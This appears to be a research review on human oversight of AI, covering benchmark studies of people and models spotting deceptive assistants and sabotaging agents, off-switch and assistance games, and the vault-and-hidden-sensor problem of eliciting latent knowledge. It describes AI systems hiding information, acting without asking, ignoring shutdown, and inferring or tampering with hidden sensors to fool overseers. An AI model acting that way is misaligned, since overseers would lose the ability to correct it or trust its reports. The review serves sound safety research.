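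### How large the complementarity region is

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources and put them to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to over 420 people they recruited online. The model answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted. At least three people answered each question, and the majority's answer counted. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI entirely. The researchers dropped one source because the model got 98.3% of its questions right, and used 952 of the remaining questions for the final test:

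| Task | People right | AI right | Only people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% | 6.1% |
| Reading comprehension on long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 6.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 10.2% |
| Expert exam questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| Spotting a chat assistant with a secret aim | 83.3% | 81.7% | 11.7% |
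| Spotting an agent that carries out a harmful side task | 42.2% | 57.8% | 21.9% |
| Spotting a chat assistant that defends false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% | 11.7% |
| All 952 questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 8.9% |

In the three spotting tasks, people read a transcript and decided whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. People did comparatively well at these tasks, which are the closest to real oversight. They even beat the model at spotting assistants with a secret aim, though only by 50 transcripts to 49. The spotting tasks made up 19% of the test but accounted for a third of the answers that only people got right.

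Some of those answers were probably lucky. The published rates imply that the model misjudged 49 of the 184 transcripts, and that people judged 28 of those 49 correctly. Each answer was yes or no, so tossing a coin would have got about 25 right. People and the model both did badly on the agents with a harmful side task. About two thirds of the transcripts in that collection were deceptive, so calling them all suspicious would probably have beaten both.

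Perfect routing, which always picks the right answer if either party has it, would score 77.8% on the whole test. That figure includes lucky guesses, which no routing rule could identify in advance, so the highest achievable score is lower by an unknown amount.

Xu and colleagues read the transcripts and found signs of real skill. People caught social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. In the agents' logs, people recognised kinds of fraud familiar from everyday life, while the model noticed wrong amounts buried in routine work. These patterns are plausible, but each comes from only a few transcripts.

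The complementarity region was somewhat larger in a bigger study focused on safety. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including ones that involved spotting lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would score 78.0%. The results for Google's Gemini were similar.

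Neither 8.9% nor 12.7% is a good estimate for oversight work in general, because both research groups looked for tasks that are difficult for AI. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial. They rejected one test of finding hidden flaws in code because AI got 95.8% right, and near-perfect scores like this were the most common reason for rejecting a test. On a test like that, people could correct the AI in at most about one case in 25.

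Still, Shi and colleagues found that pairing a model with people could improve accuracy more than pairing it with a second model. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions, whereas people's errors overlapped less with either model's. On the held-out test questions, perfect routing between the two models would score 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a model and people. Guesswork may account for part of this difference too, since someone who guesses will not make the same mistakes as a model.

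### Whether the AI's confidence can find these cases

A rule that sends an AI system's least confident answers to people helps only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tuned several such rules on 40% of their questions and tested them on the other 60%. The best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of four questions out of 952, which is far too few to distinguish from chance. Of the 85 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, the routing sent 9 to people.

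After statistical adjustment, the model's average confidence was 81% on questions that both it and people got right, 77% on those that only it got right, 65% on those that only people got right, and 52% on those that both got wrong. So a rule that hands over the model's least confident answers mostly gives people questions that they can't answer either. Even with a cut-off chosen using the test answers, the rule would have scored only 69.5%.

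On the spotting tasks, the model's confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was about as likely to be higher for the wrong answer as for the right one. Better calibration (making stated probabilities match how often the answers are right) would not fix this. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

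Routing by confidence did work for Jain and colleagues, who had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using people's answers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would on new sentences, but a range of other cut-offs also produced a gain.

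The two studies differ mainly in how people did when the AI was unsure. In the fact-checking study, people beat the AI by about 11 percentage points on those cases. On the AI's least confident answers in Xu and colleagues' test, the majority of people were right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so there was little to gain by switching to the human answer. Anyone who can use a search engine has a fair chance of checking a sentence, but few people can work out the structure of an organic molecule. The overall gap between people and AI was also much wider in Xu and colleagues' test, at 19 points instead of 7.

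The two studies agree quite well on similar tasks. On factual questions that need a web search, Xu and colleagues' routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of only three questions. Jain and colleagues found the same 1.6-point gain. With so few questions, the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the two studies are consistent. The second study also included kinds of question on which the method fails.

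Shi and colleagues tested many more ways of using confidence, in 260 set-ups that varied the task, the measure of confidence and the form of human input. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using the more accurate of the human and the AI.

The researchers also tried routing questions by subject instead of by confidence. They turned the patterns from the earlier study into written instructions, such as sending social manipulation to people and technical sabotage to AI, and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, apply them to each question. Compared with letting that model answer everything, the instructions raised accuracy by 4.6 points on spotting lies and lowered it by 6.9 points on questions about different cultures. Across the eight tasks, the instructions made no significant difference. An organisation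 probably can't rely on another study's list of what people are good at, and would have to compare people and AI on its own work.

### How assistance changes what people catch

An organisation can use an AI to help a person instead of choosing between them. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on questions where the model had low confidence. One was top-2 assistance, which showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised individuals' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

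About two thirds of the improvement came on questions the model got right, where people could simply adopt its answer. Top-2 assistance raised their accuracy on these questions by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time. People who are more accurate only because they agree with the AI more often are no better at overseeing it.

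In the larger study, the same kind of help made people worse at catching errors. Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, to discourage them from adopting its top answer. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans. With help, they identified 81.2% of the detailed ones, down from 89.7% without it.

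The researchers can't show that people were assigned to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People's accuracy on look-up questions fell by 26.3 points when they saw the assistant's suggestions, probably because the assistant could not search the web. The drop is still concerning, because people may have been able to find the answers online but settled for the assistant's suggestions.

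The second kind of help, subtask delegation, comes closer to using people for what only they know. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers those it is confident about, asks a person the rest, and combines the answers. In Xu and colleagues' test, this raised people's accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that require several separate look-ups. It produced no correct answers on the 17 transcripts in the spotting tasks.

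The model had broken down the subject matter of the transcripts instead of the question of whether the AI in them was misbehaving. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments and answered them all itself. A person who could have spotted the fraud had no chance to do so, because the model decided what to ask her.

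Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall question. Their version, which used Gemini, raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%. But on questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers instead of supplying their own.

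The most promising form of help was showing people evidence without a conclusion. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on the 280 sentences on which their AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people only its search results and selected quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and the AI's errors did not mislead them. When groups of people judged the same sentences with this evidence, accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%.

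Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Routing to these more experienced people without assistance scored 90.3%. An organisation might therefore gain about as much by training its overseers as by giving them an AI assistant.

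### Answering only the questions one knows

An oversight method can also appear to work for reasons that will not last. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people with an AI assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people without it. The researchers thought this was partly due to skills such as cross-examining the assistant. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the transcripts and suggests that people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

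On the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, which suggests that cross-examining the AI was not the main thing that helped people. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and were most accurate when they sent none. This is not conclusive, since people may talk for longer about harder questions. The explanation that people already knew the answers also fits only this half of the experiment. In the other half, people answered questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full, so they could rarely have known the answer already, and the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

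The accuracy gain from this strategy equals the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the AI's error rate on those questions. Suppose she knows the answers to 300 questions out of 1,000. If the AI gets 40% of those wrong, she corrects 120 answers and raises accuracy by 12 percentage points. If a better model gets 5% wrong, she corrects 15 and raises it by 1.5 points. In both cases she hasn't checked the other 700 answers, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant to address.

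*Confirmation bias* concludes that this advantage diminishes as models become more capable. That is right for exam questions, whose answers a better model can learn. But an overseer with private information should follow the same strategy, overriding the AI when she knows something that settles the question and otherwise leaving its answer alone. If the 300 questions depend on facts the AI cannot obtain, such as whether the ramp flooded this morning, its error rate on them will not necessarily fall as it improves.

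The same researchers then tested people on questions that few of them could answer unaided. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed two-choice questions with a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own accuracy.

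In the main experiment, 106 people spent several weeks on 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answers and could research them online. Half also received suggestions from the model about what to look up, which gave them no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. So access to outside information is not enough if people use it mainly to confirm what the AI told them.

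### When people and AI see the same material

In all these benchmark studies, people and AI worked from largely the same material. Both read the same question or transcript, and people could often search the web, as could some of the models. The results therefore measure differences in skill, unlike the radiology experiments in which only the doctors saw the patient's history. When people caught a manipulative assistant that the AI missed, they had no information the AI lacked, so a more capable model could learn to catch it too.

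The figures are already out of date. Models far more capable than GPT-5-mini now exist, and the fact-checking AI and the models in *Confirmation bias* are older still. As models improve, it is reasonable to expect the region where people catch what AI misses to shrink on these tasks. The participants were mostly ordinary people working online, and specialists might catch more. We also can't tell from these figures how often an overseer with private information would catch an error.

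Fieldwork better shows what people can notice because they know their own work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Its results fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

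When the scientists reviewed the agent's procedure, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers came out right. The scientists recognised the problem because they knew how their laboratory does such calculations and why the differences between flies matter. A benchmark that scores only final answers would have marked the agent as correct and would not have counted the scientists' discovery as catching an error. Accuracy figures like those above may therefore miss some of what an overseer contributes.

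Such discoveries can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Knowing the subject can reduce the reading. In another task at the laboratory, an agent had to determine when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, a researcher can tell without reading the code that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

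This check can miss errors too. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the legs still alternate on the graph.

The agent could have been given most of what the scientists knew. How flies walk is public knowledge, and someone could write the laboratory's methods into the agent's instructions. The team debated how much to include, and the project's supervisor worried that very detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. In everyday use, detailed instructions would help because the agent would make fewer mistakes, but the scientists would have to anticipate which parts of their method it might get wrong. They might not have thought to forbid using one fly to represent the rest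 until they saw an agent do it.

The fieldwork can't show how often people catch such errors because it includes no count of the ones nobody noticed. Passi and Singh describe a few errors that scientists in one laboratory found or knew to look for.

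## When an AI has reason to defer to a person who knows something it does not

An overseer can use what she knows only if the AI system gives her the chance. The scientists who caught the mistake in the fruit-fly analysis could review the agent's work after it was finished. But an agent that deletes files or moves a heavy load may do damage before anyone looks, so it matters whether the agent asks first.

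Designers could try to build in a rule that the system must always ask. Game theorists have studied whether an AI trying to do what a person wants would choose to ask her without such a rule, because her answer would help it. They use assistance games, in which the person and the AI share a goal but have different information.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth an amount U to a person, where U may be negative. She knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

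Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If the robot waits and the person is rational, she will allow the good action and block the bad one, so the expected value is 8 (0.8 × 10). The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected harm she would prevent (0.2 × 20).

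In general, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

- E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), the expected benefit that the robot would lose by switching itself off
- E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), the expected harm that it would risk by acting immediately

The gain from deferring to the person is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds however capable the robot is, as long as the person knows the action's value, U, and the robot does not.

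Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly treat U as a matter of the person's preferences, but they note that a robot could know her preferences exactly and still choose something she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks a key fact. The caretaker knows a fact of this kind, that the ramp floods, so by the same argument a delivery-planning AI has a reason to consult him.

Waiting helps only because the person's decision depends on U. Lightning might also switch the robot off, but it is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so waiting for lightning would never be better than deciding without it. A person who often makes mistakes is somewhere between lightning and a person who makes none. In the example, waiting is still better than acting if she chooses wrongly less than a third of the time. But if the robot learns more about her and becomes 98% sure that the action is good, waiting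 is better only if she errs less than about 4% of the time. As the robot learns more about what she wants, it has reason to tolerate fewer mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

Designers can't solve this problem by keeping the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself. An AI that learns the facts that only the person used to know therefore loses much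 of its reason to ask her.

### When both sides have private information

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is rarely true of a weaker overseer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or do nothing, but the two cannot otherwise communicate. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code has these payoffs:

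| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 simply fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks. If the user has version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, the average is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff over both versions is therefore 1.

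Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The only change is that legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where it is worth +3. When the assistant always asked, the user refused this code because she couldn't rule out a crash. Legacy code and version 1.0 occur together a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff rises by 3/4, to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

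The user in this example is perfectly rational, shares the assistant's goal and knows something important that it doesn't, yet the assistant serves her best by sometimes bypassing her. Her knowledge is still valuable, since the expected payoff would be only 1/2 if the assistant made every decision alone. But a well-meaning AI may not always defer to a person who knows something it doesn't, because it may also know something the person doesn't.

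Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's information includes everything relevant that the other side knows, the better-informed side can make every decision without any loss. The AI can therefore always defer if its observations add nothing to the person's, and it never needs to defer if hers add nothing to its own. This holds even if neither knows everything about the situation.

The same is true if one side can tell the other everything it has observed. If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, she can decide alone and choose correctly every time, for an expected payoff of 2. If she can tell it which version she has, it can decide alone for the same expected payoff, but she is then no longer in charge.

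### How informing a person can make the AI ask less

It seems natural that an AI would defer more to a better-informed person. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite, using a version of the game with three operating systems and two types of code. All six combinations are equally likely, and the AI again knows only the type of code:

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
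|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user can see only the first digit of her version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The best strategy is for the AI to always ask and for her to agree only if she has version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. Once she can see the full number, the best strategy is for the AI to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI now asks her in fewer cases.

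This happens because the additional information changes what she approves. Once she knows the full version number, she also approves running the code on version 1.1, where type B code gains more than type A code loses. This makes her approval a better guide for type B code but a worse one for type A. The type A payoffs add up to 3 under her old rule, 1 under her new rule, and 2 if the AI runs the code without asking. The AI therefore had a reason to ask her about type A code only before she learned the full version number.

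Two other obvious remedies, giving the AI less information and letting it send the person a more detailed message, can also make the AI defer less in some of the paper's cases. In one case, adding a single possible message changes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Better information never lowers the best payoff that the two can achieve together, and in these examples the AI bypasses the person because that serves her better. However, Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a game may not capture everything she cares about. An overseer who sees an AI run code without asking may also be unable to tell whether it is following the best joint strategy or has gone wrong. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise outside specially constructed examples.

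### A warning that nobody would heed

An AI can also have a reason to stay silent about a danger if it expects the person to ignore its warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. The robot can sense whether the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see from the floor. She knows how much she would mind an accident, but the robot doesn't.

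If the bracket is sound, the grasp is worth +430 to the operator on average, mainly because it saves time. If the bracket has collapsed, there is a 70% chance that the whole stack topples (−1,000), a 20% chance that the item falls (−700) and a 10% chance that nothing goes wrong immediately (0), which averages −840. Before the robot inspects the shelf, it and the operator both put the chance of a collapsed bracket at 30%, so the grasp has an expected value to her of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would stop the grasp only if she put that chance above about 34%.

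The robot can either act or ask, and asking reduces the payoff by 100. The operator can't intervene unless it asks. Suppose she treats its requests as routine, so that a request doesn't change her estimate of the danger. She will tell the robot to go ahead, because the expected payoff of +49 is better than 0. Since asking wouldn't change her answer and would reduce the payoff, the robot goes ahead without asking even when it has detected the collapsed bracket. The accident happens even though the two share a goal, the robot knows about the danger, and the operator would stop the grasp if she knew too.

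Suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grasp. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop it. When there is a hazard, asking therefore gains 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average, minus 100 for the request, which leaves 320. Since 30% of grasps are hazardous, the average gain across all grasps is 96.

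These requests help only if the robot doesn't also ask about too many safe grasps. Under Tong's formula, each unnecessary request subtracts 315 on average: 100 for asking and 215 for the 50% chance of losing a grasp worth 430. If the robot also asked about 44% of safe grasps, the whole gain would disappear.

The accident also depends on the robot being unable to cancel the grasp by itself. If it could cancel, it would often not need to ask. Asking would be better than canceling only if some operators would gain enough from the grasp, even with a collapsed bracket, to make it worth finding out whether this operator was one of them.

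The operator can also learn from experience. If the hazard persists and the robot keeps acting, she will probably see an accident after the first grasp and change her mind. The robot could instead ask, even though she will ignore the first request, so that she takes the next one seriously. In both cases, the first hazardous grasp goes ahead.

### Hiding information to help

An AI that shares a person's goal may have a reason to hide information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines observation interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

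A user may ask for a list of the available versions of a program when only the AI knows which ones work with her other software. If the AI can't message her, it can help by removing the incompatible versions from the list. An AI may also misrepresent a user's options to learn her preferences from her choice. If she is prone to mistakes, it may replace a detailed manual with a short summary to make her decision easier.

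The user learns more from the short list than she would from the full one, but only if she knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions. Otherwise, she loses information without realising it. Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI has no need to filter the list if it can freely tell her what it knows. If she can also tell it her preferences, it has no need to misrepresent her options to learn them. But a person's tendency to make mistakes can give the AI a reason to withhold details even when neither side has private information.

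In a simulation of a person choosing among five products, the AI gained nothing by hiding products when it had no private information, but its incentive to hide them grew as it had more. This complicates oversight because the overseers who most need to see what an AI is doing are those who know much less than it does. An overseer also can't tell a helpful filter from a deceptive one from the filtered list alone.

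### Costs, mistakes and wrong models

The games of Garber and colleagues assume that the person is rational, that her feedback is free, that the two interact only once, and that both know the rules of the game. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that small changes to the first three assumptions can produce an AI that does not defer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early kind of assistance game, and corrigibility means allowing people to correct or shut down the system.)

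A real person may get the facts wrong or, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest, approve something she had rejected. Her time is also valuable. In the first off-switch example, waiting was worth 4, so the robot should stop asking if the time each interruption takes is worth more than that. When the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth only 0.4. But the robot would still have a reason to ask about a rare disaster, since removing a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 is worth 10. This fits Freedman and Gleave's suggestion that an AI that is only nearly corrigible may still protect people against the most catastrophic outcomes, though this protection depends on the AI estimating the chance of a disaster reasonably well.

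Waiting can also put an AI at a disadvantage because someone else may act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AI systems still defer when several of them interact. Two systems that would each wait for approval if no other system were involved may both act immediately if each expects the other not to wait.

A more basic problem is that the AI's model of the situation may be wrong. Suppose the delivery-planning AI is certain that the side entrance is safe. When the caretaker objects, it can only conclude that he has made a mistake, so his knowledge of the ramp has no effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a shutdown button should work even if the designers have made errors like this, since people may need it when the system is malfunctioning. The paper suggests instead using a small, carefully verified module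 to carry out shutdown commands, in a system that has no incentive to remove or ignore the module.

Some guarantees also exclude cases where the overseer knows something the AI does not. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an AI in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, one of which is that the AI knows what the person has observed. The proof therefore does not cover an overseer with private facts, though an AI might still shut down for her.

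### When the AI's goals differ

The most important assumption is that the AI and the person share a goal, but an AI can still have reason to defer when their goals differ. In the earlier example, the robot sees an 80% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of −20. If it also gains a private bonus whenever it acts, it still has a reason to wait as long as the bonus is below 20, because the actions the person would block are then bad for the robot too. With a larger bonus, it does better by acting without asking her. So an AI whose goals differ modestly from the person's still has a reason to ask when the possible harm is large, but an AI that cares only about its bonus has no reason to wait.

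*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated interactions in which an AI either acts or asks, and a person decides whether to intervene if it asks. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an AI that benefits from acting without asking cannot make the person worse off by doing so. One condition is that a single function captures how each side's payoff changes when that side alone changes its behaviour. Another is that the person does not benefit simply from the AI asking more often. Both conditions hold when the two sides have identical rewards, but then the result is obvious.

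Weaker guarantees hold when the AI's and the person's goals differ slightly. If the total values they expect never differ by more than δ, then whenever the AI gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, the person gains too. In another version, the AI's reward and the person's reward may each differ from a common reward by at most κ at every step. If the AI benefits from acting instead of asking at a given point, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight both give to the next step's reward relative to the current one.

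The second limit can be very loose. If κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, it allows a loss of 40, while the penalty for a safety violation in one of the paper's simulations is 50. The limit can therefore allow tiny differences at each step to add up to almost as much harm as the oversight is meant to prevent.

Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one playing the AI and the other the human overseer, in simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The model playing the AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and only 3.9% of safe ones. Both models received the same reward, which penalised safety violations and unnecessary interruptions. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn when to ask, if their training rewards it, but it provides none about human overseers or about an AI whose goals differ substantially from its overseer's.

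Most of the other results offer little protection against such an AI. Garber and colleagues' result that the better-informed side can decide alone is reassuring only if both sides want the same thing. Tong's operator can trust the robot's requests because the robot also wants to avoid accidents. A robot that cared only about speed would not ask, so she could learn nothing about the bracket from its silence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that a shutdown request is evidence of what the person wants, which matters to an AI that cares about her preferences but gives an indifferent one little reason to obey.

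Designers could instead make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. Better performance on the task could therefore never outweigh the duty to defer. Nayebi proves that such an AI defers in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, so its deference does not depend on being unsure what the person wants.

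Strict deference can lower the payoff. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that always asks earns 1 instead of 7/4. But if it can also tell the user which type of code it has, she can make every decision correctly, and the pair earns 2. Honest communication from the AI can therefore remove this loss, at least when the user has time to listen and can understand what it tells her. If training has given the AI other goals, though, she can't count on it to defer or to be honest, and she needs a way to check its reports that doesn't depend on its goodwill.

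## Whether an overseer can keep an observation the AI does not foresee

An overseer who doubts an AI system's reports can check for herself, but the AI may have arranged what she sees. She is safer with a source of observations that the AI did not take into account when it acted. Much of the debate about whether she can keep such a source is about a thought experiment involving a vault.

### The diamond in the vault

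Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the vault in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. An AI system guards a diamond in the vault and can predict what the camera there will show after any plan it might carry out. Its owners want it to choose plans that keep the diamond safe. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains that this is difficult because the diamond can appear on camera either because it is still there or because someone has tampered with the camera.

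The AI may know whether the diamond is there, so the owners would like to ask it. To train it to answer, they have people watch the footage and judge for themselves, then reward the AI for giving the same answers. Two ways of answering earn full reward. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's own model of the vault implies, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

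If the camera is accurate in all 10,000 training examples, both ways of answering get a perfect score, so the owners can't tell from the scores which one the AI has learned. The two ways give different answers only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If the owners also use the answers to choose between plans, a human simulator will rate a plan that fools the camera as highly as one that stops the thief.

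ARC named this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A fact is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. In the vault example, the AI knows more than the overseer, and she needs a private observation to find out whether it is telling her what it knows.

### A sensor kept in reserve

John Maxwell, responding to the ARC report, proposed installing another sensor on a closed circuit that does not appear in the AI's model of the vault. The owners would train the AI using only the camera, then secretly check the hidden sensor. An AI that planned only to make the camera footage look right would have no reason to make the sensor reading look right too. If the camera and sensor disagreed, the owners would know that their training had failed.

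Maxwell compared this to how machine-learning researchers train a model on one part of their data and hold back another part, the test set, to check whether what the model learned holds beyond its training examples. If they check the test score after every change and keep the changes that raise it, they gradually fit the model to the test set as well.

The hidden sensor also becomes less useful with repeated use. Suppose a faulty AI has a 5% chance of getting past it by luck. If the owners check up to 20 faulty versions, with independent chances, and keep the first that passes, the chance that one gets through is 64%. This can happen even if no version has information about the sensor, because the owners are using it to select the AI. Maxwell added that looking at the sensor repeatedly during development makes the AI more likely to learn to satisfy a person who can see every sensor.

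The comparison with a test set is also limited, because an ordinary image classifier can't affect its test set, but an AI that acts in a building might find the sensor.

### What the AI could infer

Christiano considered a version of the proposal in which people see the hidden sensor's readings before they answer the training questions. He worried that the AI would simply learn a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors and reports what a person who saw them all would conclude. This might take little more computation than predicting what someone would conclude from the camera alone.

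The AI might notice the sensor, or infer where it is from what it knows about the owners' past actions. If it is unsure whether the sensor exists, it can predict what such a sensor would show and assume that a person will see it. Similarly, someone padding an expenses claim who can make all the records agree doesn't need to know which ones the accountant will check.

Making everything agree takes work, however, and the owners can use that. Suppose they put working sensors in two of ten places, chosen at random. An AI that can make only five of the ten places look right, and can't tell which are in use, escapes notice 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). The owners need a choice that the AI can't predict and more places than it can cover, but they don't have to hide that they use sensors. Christiano's objection is decisive only if the AI can cover every place or find out which ones are in use.

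Maxwell also suggested training a model to predict the reading of a sensor at any position and angle. The owners would collect training data by placing real sensors at random, and could then ask for the readings of sensors they had never installed. Christiano saw two problems. First, every sensor in the training data exists, so if the model has information that a particular sensor doesn't exist, a question about it is unlike anything in training and may get a strange answer. Second, if the sensor had existed, the AI might have found it and tampered with it, and the correct prediction would then be the tampered reading.

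An overseer could instead wait until the AI has finished and then decide what to inspect, perhaps with another AI designing the experiment. But the first AI may already have interfered with the equipment she would use, and the experiment itself could create false evidence of tampering. One remedy is to trust only short experiments, on the assumption that exposing tampering takes fewer steps than faking it.

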